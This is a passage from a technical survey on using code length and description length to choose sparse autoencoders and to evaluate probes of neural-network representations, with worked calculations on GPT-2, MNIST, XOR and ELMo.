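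$$\text{bits per activation} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 |D|)$$

where $B$ is the number of bits for each nonzero coefficient and $|D|$ is the dictionary width. Each active feature needs $\log_2|D|$ bits to identify it and $B$ bits for its strength. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) takes the picture literally. It uses an SAE to compress the activations that AI agents exchange and calculates the bandwidth with the same formula, at 12 bits per index for a dictionary of 4,096 features.

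*Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) describes a transformer that sends its activations from one machine to another through a learned code. The transformer predicts text as well with 150 bits per token as with the 12,288 bits per token of the uncompressed activations. Such a code is short, but its individual numbers need not mean anything to a person.

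*Interpretability as Compression* therefore adds a second requirement, independent additivity. If $e(z)$ is the explanation of a set of coefficients, then

$$e(z) \approx \sum_i e(z_i),$$

so a person can explain each active feature separately and put the explanations together. In the paper's example, "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" add up to "the big blue bouncy ball". Without this property a reader might have to consider features in combination, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs (own calculation). Ordinary SAEs qualify because their decoders simply add feature vectors. A nonlinear decoder might allow a shorter code, but the meaning of one coefficient could then depend on all the others.

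Additivity also requires the total number of bits to be the sum of the code lengths of the individual features, each coded without reference to the rest. The proposal is therefore to prefer the shortest code among those that people can read one feature at a time, rather than the shortest code overall.

The selection procedure has five steps:

1. Set a tolerance, which is the largest acceptable error. The error can be the squared error of the reconstruction or the rise in the model's own loss when researchers replace its activations with reconstructions.
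2. Train a set of SAEs with different widths and sparsity levels that all meet the tolerance.
3. Round the coefficients more and more coarsely until the error exceeds the tolerance, to find how much precision they need.
4. Compute the code length of each SAE from the frequencies of the rounded values.
5. Choose the SAE with the shortest code.

Step 4 replaces the bound with an entropy, the average code length when common values get short codes and rare values get long ones. If feature $i$ takes the rounded value $\alpha$ with probability $p^i_\alpha$, the total is

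$$H = -\sum_{i}\sum_{\alpha} p^i_\alpha \log_2 p^i_\alpha.$$

Zero counts as one of the values a feature's activation can take. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens, with 32 equally likely strengths when active, contributes 0.13 bits per token. About 0.08 of that encodes whether the feature is active, and 0.05 encodes how strongly (own calculation).

### A calculation for GPT-2

To illustrate the bound, the paper compares three ways of describing an activation in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The first uses a public SAE for layer 8 with 25,000 features and an L0 of 65. The second sends the activation's 768 numbers directly. The third uses the lookup table, with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. Every number takes 7 bits.

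| Description | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| Raw activation | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| Lookup table, as printed | 7 × 1,999 | 13,993 |
| Lookup table, by the paper's formula (own calculation) | 7 + 1,999 | 2,006 |

The printed figure for the lookup table is wrong. Identifying one of $50{,}257^{128}$ entries takes $128 \times \log_2 50{,}257 \approx 1{,}999$ bits, and the formula adds 7 bits for the coefficient. When a reader of the forum version asked about the figure, Ayonrinde confirmed that it came from multiplying by 7 instead of adding, and pointed out that even 1,999 bits is more than the SAE needs. That is correct, but the lookup table's corrected code is only 1.4 times as long as the SAE's, rather than ten times, and is shorter than the raw activations.

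The bound shows how the criterion limits dictionary width. If the researcher doubles the dictionary to 50,000 features, each active feature takes 22.6 bits to encode instead of 21.6, so the code gets shorter only if L0 falls from 65 to 62 or less (own calculation). Going by L0 alone, the researcher would favour the wider dictionary even if L0 fell only to 64.

The comparison is weak evidence that the SAE is the best of the three, partly because the totals are upper bounds. Listing 65 features one after another wastes bits on their order, which the receiver does not need. If all 25,000 features are equally common, the entropy formula reduces the SAE's total to about 1,107 bits. But the lookup table's total is also too high, because it uses as many bits for 128 tokens of English as for 128 random tokens. The table would have the shorter code if identifying a sequence took fewer than 8.6 bits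 per token (own calculation), and language models predict ordinary text with fewer bits than that. The main objection to the lookup table is then its enormous size, which the bound omits.

The paper also acknowledges that the comparison is "slightly unfair", because the SAE reproduces only 93% of the variance in the activations while the other two descriptions are lossless. If the same 7% error is allowed for the 768 raw numbers, Shannon's rate-distortion formula shows that some code can describe them in at most about 1,473 bits on average over long sequences, whatever their distribution (own calculation). Most of the SAE's apparent fourfold saving over raw activations therefore comes from the error it is allowed. A code that reaches Shannon's limit would generally mix the numbers together and so violate independent additivity, so the SAE keeps an advantage in readability but has no clear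 advantage in bits.

### Strokes, digits and fragments

The paper's only full run of the five steps uses MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey trained SAEs with many combinations of width and L0, all with a squared error of 0.0150 on test images. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the strongest coefficients across a batch of inputs and so let the researcher set the average L0 directly. Rounding each nonzero coefficient to about 5 bits changed the error by only about 0.0001.

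The code was shortest at an intermediate L0, where the features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 had longer codes because they needed many coefficients, and their features were small fragments or patterns spread over the image. Very wide dictionaries with a low L0 had longer codes because specifying which features were active took more bits, and their features resembled whole digits from the dataset.

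This is the paper's most appealing result, since a person would also break a digit into strokes and nothing in the calculation refers to strokes. However, the paper judged the features by inspecting a sample of them, without independent raters. The SAEs also learned from the images themselves, not from the activations of a network trained on them. The experiment therefore shows that code length can pick out sensible parts of a picture, but not whether it picks out the units of a network. The paper also states in a footnote that it does not guarantee that an SAE's features are the "true" factors behind the data.

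The result also covers only one error tolerance. The forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* warns that code length cannot always exclude the extreme solutions, because the outcome depends on the tolerance and the dataset. A commenter there asked whether one SAE might have the shorter code at a loose tolerance and another at a strict one. Ayonrinde expected this to happen if every coefficient had the same precision, but had not tested it rigorously. If the ranking changes with tolerance, choosing the best SAE by code length requires first deciding how much error is acceptable.

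### When splitting a feature shortens the code

The paper distinguishes good feature splitting from bad. A wider dictionary gains real distinctions when it replaces a feature for mathematical terms with separate ones for quantifiers and category theory. An early SAE gained very little from having dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. L0 rewards both kinds of splitting equally, but a toy model in the paper shows how code length can tell some cases apart.

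In the model, two features $A$ and $B$ are either on or off. An SAE can represent them with two vectors, $v_A$ and $v_B$, and use both when both are on. Or it can have three features that never occur together: $A$ without $B$, $B$ without $A$, and a combined feature $v_A + v_B$. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly. The second has a lower L0 if $A$ and $B$ are ever on together, because it then uses one feature instead of two.

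Let $H(p)$ be the average number of bits needed to record whether a feature with probability $p$ is on. Two features take $H(p_A) + H(p_B)$ bits. If $q$ is the probability that both are on, three features take $H(p_A - q) + H(p_B - q) + H(q)$ bits. The table shows the totals when $A$ and $B$ are each on for 10% of inputs.

| Probability that both are on | L0, two features | L0, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
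|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 0.05 (own calculation, as above) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

If the features are independent, the two-feature dictionary has the shorter code, although its L0 is higher. If they occur together on 5% of inputs, splitting gives the shorter code. The two codes are equally long at a joint probability of about 0.025, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.16 (own calculation).

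Unlike L0, code length thus gives a reason not to add a feature for every chance combination. But many meaningful features of text have correlations well above 0.16, and code length would favour a combined feature for them whether or not a person would find it natural. The preference also depends on coding each feature separately, since a code that exploited the correlation would give the two dictionaries the same code length.

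### Animals and birds

Some features are related by logic, and there the paper recommends changing the SAE. Every bird is an animal. As in the earlier example of dogs, an ordinary SAE can lower its L0 by learning one feature for birds and another for all other animals. The alternative is a tree. The sender first says whether the input is an animal, and only if it is does she say whether it is a bird. With $p_A$ for animals and $p_B$ for birds, the two costs are

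$$\text{separate: } H(p_A - p_B) + H(p_B), \qquad \text{tree: } H(p_A) + p_A\,H(p_B/p_A).$$

If 20% of inputs are about animals, including 5% about birds, separate features for birds and other animals take 0.896 bits per input, and a tree takes 0.884 (own calculation). The tree's L0 is higher, at 0.25 instead of 0.20, because a bird activates both the animal feature and the bird feature. The paper's printed formula would give 0.45, apparently because it adds the probability that an animal is a bird instead of the probability that an input is about a bird. The tree's code is never longer, because it uses the relation between the two features that the separate code ignores. The paper argues that the tree still satisfies independent additivity because a person can read each tree on its own.

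The saving depends on the tree, and more natural features alone don't produce it. If an SAE has one feature for all animals and another for birds but codes them separately, it needs $H(0.20) + H(0.05) = 1.008$ bits, more than the code for birds and non-bird animals needs. With an ordinary SAE, the criterion would therefore select the "animal, except birds" feature, which most people would consider an artefact.

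The cat-and-dog layer from the first section gives a similar result. When its three activations are equally common and each feature has its own code, the dictionary $\{a, d\}$ and the sparser $\{a,\ a+d\}$ both take 1.84 bits per input, so researchers cannot use code length to choose between them. A tree that places dogs under animals takes 1.58 bits (own calculation). Code length helps in such cases only when researchers also compare SAEs whose structure can express the hierarchy, which requires knowing or learning which features belong under which.

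### The choosing problem

So far the choice has been between dictionaries. Ayonrinde later pointed out that standard SAEs leave another choice open even when the dictionary is fixed. A dictionary has more features than the layer has dimensions, so several combinations of features can add up to the same activation. Suppose one dictionary contains $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3 = f_2 - \alpha f_1$ for some positive number $\alpha$. Then

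$$f_1 + f_2 = (1+\alpha)\,f_1 + f_3.$$

Both sides describe the same activation with two active features, so error and L0 cannot distinguish them. But researchers may give $f_2$ and $f_3$ quite different labels, and the activation then has two explanations. Ayonrinde called this the choosing problem.

A trained SAE produces only one answer, the one its encoder computes. Ayonrinde replies that this is a convention. Another encoder trained for the same dictionary might give a different answer, and researchers would need a reason to trust the first.

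Code length can provide one because it accounts for how common each coefficient is. With $\alpha = 3$, the left-hand description uses $f_1$ at strength 1 and the right-hand one at strength 4. If $f_1$ has strength 1 in a quarter of the cases where it is active and strength 4 in one out of 64, these coefficients take 2 and 6 bits respectively (own calculation). The left-hand description is then shorter unless $f_3$ takes far fewer bits to send than $f_2$.

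This works only when the frequencies are known, and they depend on the encoder. If the encoder usually used the right-hand description, strength 4 would be common and would have a short code. A researcher would have to compare whole encoders by their total code length, and one may not be clearly shorter than the others.

Ayonrinde's example from a real model shows the limits of the solution. In an SAE with about 16,000 features for Google's Gemma 2, a short search found three features that roughly fit the equation with $\alpha = 0.01$. Automatic labels for one pair described the activation purely in terms of symbols, while those for the other described it in terms of expressing inability. But because $\alpha$ is so small, the two strengths of $f_1$ are 1 and 1.01, which any coarse code would round to the same value. The choice would then depend on whether $f_2$ or $f_3$ takes fewer bits to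 send, which has little to do with which label is right.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on what makes a good explanation in interpretability, gives description length more credit. It says that moving from sparsity to description length solves the problems of undesired feature splitting, the choice of width and the uniqueness of explanations. The toy models support a weaker claim, since code length sometimes favours splitting and sometimes results in a tie. The paper also warns that researchers can rescue a poor SAE explanation by widening the dictionary or activating more features. Description length discourages this to some extent, but the paper leaves open how to ensure that the chosen features cause the model's behaviour.

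### Training on code length

The main limitation Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey name is that their procedure selects among already trained SAEs, and training a large set of them takes a lot of compute. They suggested adding the entropy to the training loss, but entropy depends on rounded coefficients. A small change in a weight usually doesn't change the rounded values, so gradient descent gets no signal. To address this, they proposed either a straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding when it computes gradients, or a Bayesian prior.

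*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does something close to this. Its autoencoder makes each hidden unit a single bit, on or off, and estimates the gradient through that step. Training minimises the entropy of these bits over a batch of activations from a language model. A sparsity penalty is computed on one input at a time, whereas entropy depends on how often a unit is on across many inputs. A unit that is on half the time takes a full bit per input to encode, and one that is on 1% of the time takes 0.08 bits (own calculation). Cho and colleagues report that their method avoids the dense features that other SAEs produce and finds more interpretable features than any method they compared it with. This is the most direct support so far for training language-model dictionaries on something like code length, although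 the on–off code differs from the graded coefficients of an MDL-SAE.

Others have approached the problem from dictionary learning, adding a cost for each entry that the data use. Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, minimise

$$\|X - DR\|_F^2 + \lambda_1 \|R\|_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_{k} \|r_k\|_\infty$$

where the columns of $X$ are the data, $R$ holds the coefficients and $r_k$ is the row of coefficients for entry $k$. The first two terms measure error and sparsity, as in an SAE. The third adds the largest coefficient that each entry has on any sample, so an unused entry adds nothing.

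That third term penalizes the lookup table. Zhao and colleagues prove that removing an inessential entry improves the total whenever $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2\,\|r_k\|_\infty / \|r_k\|_1$ is more than twice the entry's largest overlap with the remaining error. The ratio of norms is 1 for an entry that a single sample uses, and 0.01 for one that a hundred samples use equally. With the settings their theory recommends, $\lambda_1 = 1.31$ and $\lambda_2 = 1.00$, the sum is 2.31 for the first entry and 1.32 for the second (own calculation). An entry that fits only one data point must therefore explain considerably more of it to be worth keeping. They estimated $\lambda_1$ from the statistics of the data, while their model fixes $\lambda_2$ at 1. A grid search found nearly the same values, 1.33 and 1.01, which suggests that researchers could skip at least part of the sweep.

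*A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) equates a loss of this kind with total description length, treating the third term as the description length of the model and the rest as that of the data, because the negative logarithm of a probability is a code length. For continuous coefficients, that holds only at a fixed precision, which the loss does not include. The loss is therefore better understood as a penalty with the same general form as a code length than as a count of bits. Zhao and colleagues ran their experiments on image patches and on the visual inputs of vision-language models, aiming for good reconstruction and faster inference.

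The bound has also been applied beyond SAEs. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses description length at a fixed distortion to compare SAEs with dictionaries of small blocks of features on DINOv3, a vision model. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) divides a network's weights, instead of its activations, into components and derives its training losses from an ideal code length. With $C$ components, each active one adds $\log_2 C$ bits to identify it, plus an amount proportional to its rank, the number of independent directions it involves. Identifying an SAE feature in a dictionary of the same size takes the same number of bits, but the components are pieces of the network's own computation, so a short code describes which parts of the network are used on an input.

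## The case that code length depends on the probe family and the amount of data

Every code length for labels discussed so far assumes that the sender and receiver have agreed on a probe family, a training procedure and a dataset. Some researchers argue that these choices are part of what the code measures. In the strongest form of this view, a representation has no code length of its own, only one relative to a probe family, a training procedure and the number of labels used for training.

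### Leaving the reader out

The obvious way to avoid this conclusion is to ask how much information about the label is present in principle, whoever reads it. That quantity is mutual information, and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* shows why it doesn't help. Let $s$ be a sentence, $h(s)$ its activations and $y$ a grammatical label. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, says that no computation on $s$ can add information about $y$, so $I(y;h(s)) \le I(y;s)$. The paper then assumes that no two sentences produce the same activations. This is plausible because there are only countably many sentences, while the space of possible vectors is continuous. The sentence can then be recovered from its activations, and the same inequality applied to that recovery gives the opposite bound. Hence

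$$I(y;h(s)) = I(y;s).$$

The activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the words do. The same is true of activations from an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct, so mutual information cannot distinguish that network from a trained one.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* recommends estimating mutual information with the most accurate probe available, however complex, because every probe's cross-entropy gives a lower bound on mutual information and a better probe gives a tighter bound. But a perfect probe would only reveal facts about the language. Representations can still differ in how easily a probe extracts the information, a notion the paper leaves for others to define.

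The paper's experiments also show how hard it is in practice to make an estimate independent of the probe. They compared activations from a multilingual version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, with fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context. The task was part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages, and each estimate came from the best of 50 neural networks. If a BERT activation determines the word, as the paper assumes, it also determines the word's fastText vector and so contains at least as much information about the tag. Yet the estimated information was lower for BERT in six of the eleven languages. In Turkish, encoding each tag took 0.36 bits given BERT and 0.23 given fastText. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite training set, which had 37,769 words for Turkish. The estimates therefore measured what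 those 50 networks could learn from the available examples.

### Information that a particular reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the reader into the definition. They start from a predictive family $\mathcal V$, the set of functions that a reader may use to turn an input into a probability distribution over labels. In probing, $\mathcal V$ is the probe family. The only condition is that the reader must be free to ignore the input. The remaining uncertainty about the label is the lowest average cost that any member of the family can approach,

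$$H_{\mathcal V}(y\mid x) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big],$$

and the usable information, written $I_{\mathcal V}(x\to y)$, is the average number of bits the reader saves by looking at the input. To find it, subtract $H_{\mathcal V}(y\mid x)$ from $H_{\mathcal V}(y)$, the lowest average cost without the input. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If it contains only linear predictions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, usable information equals the familiar $R^2$ of linear regression, multiplied by the variance of the thing predicted.

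Computation can create usable information, in violation of the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with the message's topic. But a reader limited to ordinary language processing can learn a great deal about the topic from the plain version and almost nothing from the encrypted one. A network's layers could similarly make information usable to a probe, which would explain how a layer can be more useful than the raw sentence without containing more information.

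Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that the error of an estimate is bounded by a term that grows with the complexity of the family and another that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. The bound can be loose. With 10,000 examples, and inputs and outputs of length at most 1, the bound for their linear family is about 0.45 bits at 90% probability (own calculation).

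In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), the amount of usable information depends on the representation and on the predictive model's expressiveness and inductive biases (its built-in preferences among solutions). *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information". It also uses a version for single examples, which can be negative. If an observer would give the correct label probability 1/2 without the input and 1/8 with it, the input provides −2 bits of usable information to that observer on that example, even if it helps on average.

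### A label that only some readers can find

Exclusive or (XOR) is the smallest case in which the choice of probe family changes the code length. Suppose an activation consists of two independent fair bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the label $y$ is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The activation determines the label, so their mutual information is 1 bit.

A linear probe computes a score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and converts it into a probability that $y = 1$. Whatever the weights, the four possible scores satisfy

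$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0).$$

To get every label right, the probe would need negative scores on the left and positive scores on the right, which is impossible. A label's code length is a convex function of the score, so the average code length is shortest when the probe gives every input a score of 0. The probe then assigns probability 1/2 to each label, and each label takes 1 bit to encode, the same as without the activation, so the probe's usable information is 0 bits.

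A two-layer probe can compute $u = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2)$ and $v = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$. The combination $u - 2v$ is 1 when the bits $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ and 0 when they match, so a score equal to a large multiple of $u - 2v - \tfrac12$ predicts the label almost perfectly. The usable information for two-layer probes is therefore 1 bit.

Now suppose the network recodes the activation as $(x_1, y)$, replacing $x_2$ with $y$, the XOR of the two original bits. This loses no information, since $x_2$ is the XOR of $x_1$ and $y$. The linear probe can now read $y$ directly and also gets 1 bit, but it can no longer read $x_2$.

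| Usable information in bits (own calculation) | $y$ from $(x_1,x_2)$ | $y$ from $(x_1,y)$ | $x_2$ from $(x_1,x_2)$ | $x_2$ from $(x_1,y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-layer probe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every function (mutual information) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two probes can even rank the same two representations in opposite orders, and both rankings can be correct. The linear and two-layer probes both get 0.53 bits from a third representation, a copy of $y$ with 10% of its values flipped at random. The linear probe does better with this noisy copy, since it gets 0 bits from the original pair of bits, while the two-layer probe does better with the original pair, from which it gets 1 bit (own calculation).

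Including the probe's weights in the code length does not remove the disagreement. The two-layer probe has nine weights, which take 36 bits to send if each can be any whole number from −8 to 7. The labels then take almost no bits, so this code is shorter than one bit per label once there are at least 37 labels (own calculation). A linear probe never does better than one bit per label. A researcher who tried only linear probes would report that $y$ was incompressible, and could not tell from the code length alone that another family could do better.

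### The probe family as a hypothesis

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property. Choosing a linear family, for example, is the hypothesis that the property lies along directions in activation space. They point out that description-length probing also requires this choice, because the sender must pick a family before penalising complexity within it.

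They also add something to the reader, namely what it knows before it sees the activation. Suppose a layer represents a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it ambiguous. A probe on that layer would do worse than a probe on plain word vectors, since most words are not ambiguous, and the layer would seem to add nothing. Conditional probing gives the probe both the word vector $b$ and the activation $x$, and subtracts what it achieves with the word vector alone:

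$$I_{\mathcal V}(x\to y\mid b) = H_{\mathcal V}(y\mid b) - H_{\mathcal V}(y\mid b,x).$$

This bears on the unresolved question of which ELMo layer better represents parts of speech. Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes and fine-grained English tags. When they probed each layer on its own and subtracted the result for word vectors, layer 1 scored higher than layer 2, at 0.20 bits to 0.16. When the probe also received the word vector, the two layers were nearly equal, at 0.21 and 0.20. Most of layer 1's advantage came from how easily the probe could recover information already in the word vector. In RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, part-of-speech information seemed to decay in later layers under the first method, but the information not in the word vector lasted much deeper into the network. The results for named entities and sentiment barely changed between methods, so a reader's prior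 knowledge matters for some properties and not others.

Usable information leaves out one thing that code length includes. Its definition refers to the best function in the family, however many examples a probe would need to find it. Code length adds the cost of learning. If training eventually finds the best function, the code for $n$ labels has roughly the length

$$L(n) \approx C(n) + n\,H_{\mathcal V}(y\mid x),$$

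where $C(n)$ is the learning cost. The last term depends on the representation and the probe family. The first also depends on the prior or the training procedure, and becomes a smaller share of the total as $n$ grows, provided it grows more slowly than $n$.

### When more data reverses the ranking

Suppose that encoding $n$ labels takes $100 + 0.5n$ bits with one representation and $1000 + 0.1n$ bits with another. A probe learns quickly from the first but never predicts accurately. It needs more data to learn from the second, but then predicts well. At 1,000 labels, the first code is shorter, at 600 bits to 1,100. The codes are equally long at $n = 2{,}250$, and at 10,000 labels the second is shorter, at 2,000 bits to 5,100 (own calculation). The preferred representation therefore depends on the amount of data, even when the probe family is fixed.

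*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) explains such reversals with a curve that plots a probe's loss on new data against the number of labels used to train it. Ordinary validation loss is the height of this curve at one dataset size. For a sufficiently expressive probe, mutual information corresponds to the height as the number of labels goes to infinity. The online code length is the area under the curve from zero to $n$ labels. If the curves for two representations cross, their ranking by validation loss changes at that dataset size, and their ranking by code length may change at a larger one.

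Their theoretical example extends the XOR case to $d$ bits. The label is 1 if an odd number of bits in some hidden subset are 1. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, and the other is the $d$ raw bits. A probe can use the noisy copy immediately but will always make some errors. A probe that solves linear equations can work out the hidden subset from the raw bits once it has seen enough independent examples, and then it makes no errors. If $d$ is 100 and the copy is wrong 10% of the time, the raw bits take 100 bits in total and the noisy copy takes 0.47 bits per label, so the raw bits have the shorter code after about 213 labels (own calculation). That number also depends on how the probe learns. A network trained by gradient descent can find such a rule very hard to learn, so the raw bits could need far more labels to give the shorter code, or might never do so.

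Whitney and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether this happens with real data. The first compared raw pixels of MNIST digits with two learned representations. One came from a network trained to classify photographs, and the other came from an autoencoder that was trained on the digits and compresses each image into eight numbers. The second repeated part-of-speech tagging on ELMo with Voita and Titov's code and default probe. Lengths in the table are comparable only within a row.

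| Task | Labels | Shortest code | Second | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60 | autoencoder (94) | photograph network (123) | pixels (147) |
| Digits | 31,936 | photograph network (2,165) | autoencoder (4,898) | pixels (5,002) |
| Parts of speech | 461 | layer 0 (885) | layer 1 (1,009) | layer 2 (1,018) |
| Parts of speech | 474,838 | layer 1 (52,649) | layer 2 (65,469) | layer 0 (92,403) |

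In both experiments, the representation with the shortest code changes as the number of labels grows. ELMo's context-free word vectors have the shortest code with 461 labels and by far the longest with 474,838. On the digits, the order will probably change again soon after 31,936 labels. The autoencoder's code is still slightly shorter than the code for pixels at that point, but pixels have the lower loss per label, 0.10 compared with 0.13. If those losses held steady, pixels would have the shorter code after a few thousand more labels (own calculation).

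The ELMo reversal is less damaging to Voita and Titov's results than it looks. Their procedure sends the first block of about 950 labels with a uniform code, so it would not have ranked the layers at 461 labels. They had nearly a million labels, and at that scale the order of the layers is not in doubt. The problem is more serious for properties with little labelled data. The smallest of their seven tasks had 6,851 training examples, and the Marathi data used in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* had 2,997 words. A short code on such a dataset may mainly reflect how quickly a probe learns from its first examples.

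### A threshold in place of a dataset size

Whitney and colleagues propose to fix the quality of the predictor instead of the amount of data. The researcher chooses a loss $\varepsilon$ that counts as solving the task. If $\ell(i)$ is the expected loss of a probe trained on $i$ labels, the surplus description length is

$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\ \ell(i) - \varepsilon\big).$$

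Surplus description length is the number of extra bits the online code uses compared with a predictor that had a loss of $\varepsilon$ from the start. Once the probe's loss falls below $\varepsilon$ and stays there, further labels add nothing, so the total no longer depends on dataset size. An ordinary code length keeps growing as long as the labels remain partly unpredictable.

The threshold also makes it possible to withhold judgement where a plain code length would give a ranking. If a probe has not reached $\varepsilon$ by the end of the data, the sum so far is only a lower bound. At a threshold of 0.1, all three digit representations gave only lower bounds with 60 labels, so there was no basis for choosing the autoencoder. With 31,936 labels, the photograph network had a surplus of 261 and pixels had 1,837. The autoencoder had not reached the threshold, and its surplus was at least 1,705,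 so it could have been lower or higher than the surplus for pixels.

The researcher's choice of threshold can also reverse a ranking. In the made-up example, suppose each probe uses 1 bit per label until it has learned its rule and then drops immediately to its final rate of 0.5 or 0.1 bits. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the first representation has a surplus of 100 bits and the second has 556. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the second has a surplus of 1,000 bits, while the first has no finite surplus because its rate never falls below 0.5 bits (own calculation). An explicit threshold is still easier to defend than a dataset size that happened to be available. An engineer may know what error rate is acceptable, and for research benchmarks Whitney and colleagues suggest using the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw data as the threshold. Interpretability research often has no natural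 threshold for deciding whether a network represents a property.

The threshold does not reduce the dependence on the probe. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that all their measures depend on the learning algorithm, including the probe's architecture, and suggest combining several algorithms in future work.

### Comparing whole families of probes

A more cautious approach is to report results for many probes instead of one. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and these probes form a frontier. If one representation's frontier is above another's at every level of complexity, it is better regardless of how complex a probe the reader allows. If the frontiers cross, the better representation depends on that limit.

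They trained 100 linear probes for each combination of language, representation and task, limiting either the rank of the weight matrix or its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values, which measures its size). They also trained 50 networks with up to five hidden layers. They measured these networks' complexity by how well the same architecture could memorise shuffled labels. The languages were Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish.

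On part-of-speech tagging, the context-free representations, fastText and one-hot vectors (which encode only a word's identity), surprisingly beat BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish under the nuclear-norm measure. If the only criterion had been the simplest probe, one-hot vectors would have won everywhere. However, the vectors for one-hot words were trained along with the probe, and the nuclear norm measured only the probe's weight matrix. The length of an online code would have included the bits needed to learn those vectors from the labels. This objection does not apply to the fastText vectors, which were fixed.

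Pimentel and colleagues blame the task, because looking up each word's label in the training data already tags between 72% and 87% of words correctly, depending on the language, which leaves little for context to add. They therefore turned to dependency parsing, which requires the probe to recover the whole sentence's grammatical structure. They summarised each frontier by the area it encloses. BERT scored 0.57 and fastText 0.40 in English, and the scores were 0.51 and 0.38 in Finnish. FastText stayed slightly ahead only in Marathi, with 0.27 to BERT's 0.25. The harder task therefore restored the expected ranking for most of these languages.

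They object to description length because the result depends on the prior over probes, which the researcher can adjust to favour whichever probe she likes. This objection applies directly to the variational code. In a footnote, they grant that the online code avoids part of the problem, since it depends on a probe's predictions and not on its parameters, so it can compare different kinds of model. But the researcher still chooses the models, and the result depends on how easily each one learns instead of on a prior.

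### The best probe for each representation

Another response is to let each representation have the probe that suits it best. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, do this with model evidence, the probability that a probe family gives to the observed labels before it has been fitted to them. For a family $P$ with a prior over its weights $\theta$, the evidence is

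$$p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n},P) = \int p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n},\theta)\,p(\theta\mid P)\,d\theta.$$

A probe family that is too simple gives the labels a low probability because none of its members fits them. A family that is too flexible also gives them a low probability, because it spreads probability over too many possible labellings. The negative logarithm of this probability (the evidence) is a code length, and Voita and Titov's variational code is an upper bound on it. Unlike Voita and Titov, Immer and colleagues then take the maximum over families, scoring each representation by $\max_P p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n},P)$.

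Letting the sender choose among several probe architectures adds little to the code length. Announcing which of three she is using takes 1.6 bits (own calculation), whereas the code lengths of most representations differ by thousands of bits. There is therefore little reason to rely on a single architecture when several are practical. In the XOR case, a sender who could choose between linear and two-layer probes would find the short code.

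Immer and colleagues tested linear probes and networks with one or two hidden layers on 28 tasks, using a method that also tunes how strongly each probe penalises large weights. Four were sentence-level tasks in English, and the rest covered word properties and grammatical relations in six languages. The best probe varied with both task and representation. On the word and grammar tasks, most representations other than random vectors did best with a nonlinear probe. On two sentence-level tasks, a linear probe was always best, apparently because the probes found little useful information and mostly predicted the most common label.

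FastText had higher evidence than BERT for tense and for every word-level task in Turkish, while BERT did better on case in the other languages and on grammatical relations in all of them. Immer and colleagues suggest that fastText does well in Turkish because it builds word vectors from pieces of words, and Turkish words consist of many meaningful pieces. The Turkish result agrees with Pareto probing, which measures complexity differently, so it is less likely to be an artifact of either measure.

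They also report that random representations never beat trained ones. This is weaker support than it seems, because their random vectors were new noise each time a word occurred and so contained no information. The untrained networks that had caused problems for accuracy do retain information about the words and some of their context. Their other baseline, which gives each word its own fixed random vector, is a fairer comparison, and it did better than pure noise.

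The evidence still depends on which families are on the list and on their priors. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) also objects that methods of this kind reduce inductive bias to a single number and so cannot test competing explanations of how it arises. Two representations might get the same score, one because it makes a property linear and the other because it lets a larger network learn the property from few examples.

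### What ten stable settings show

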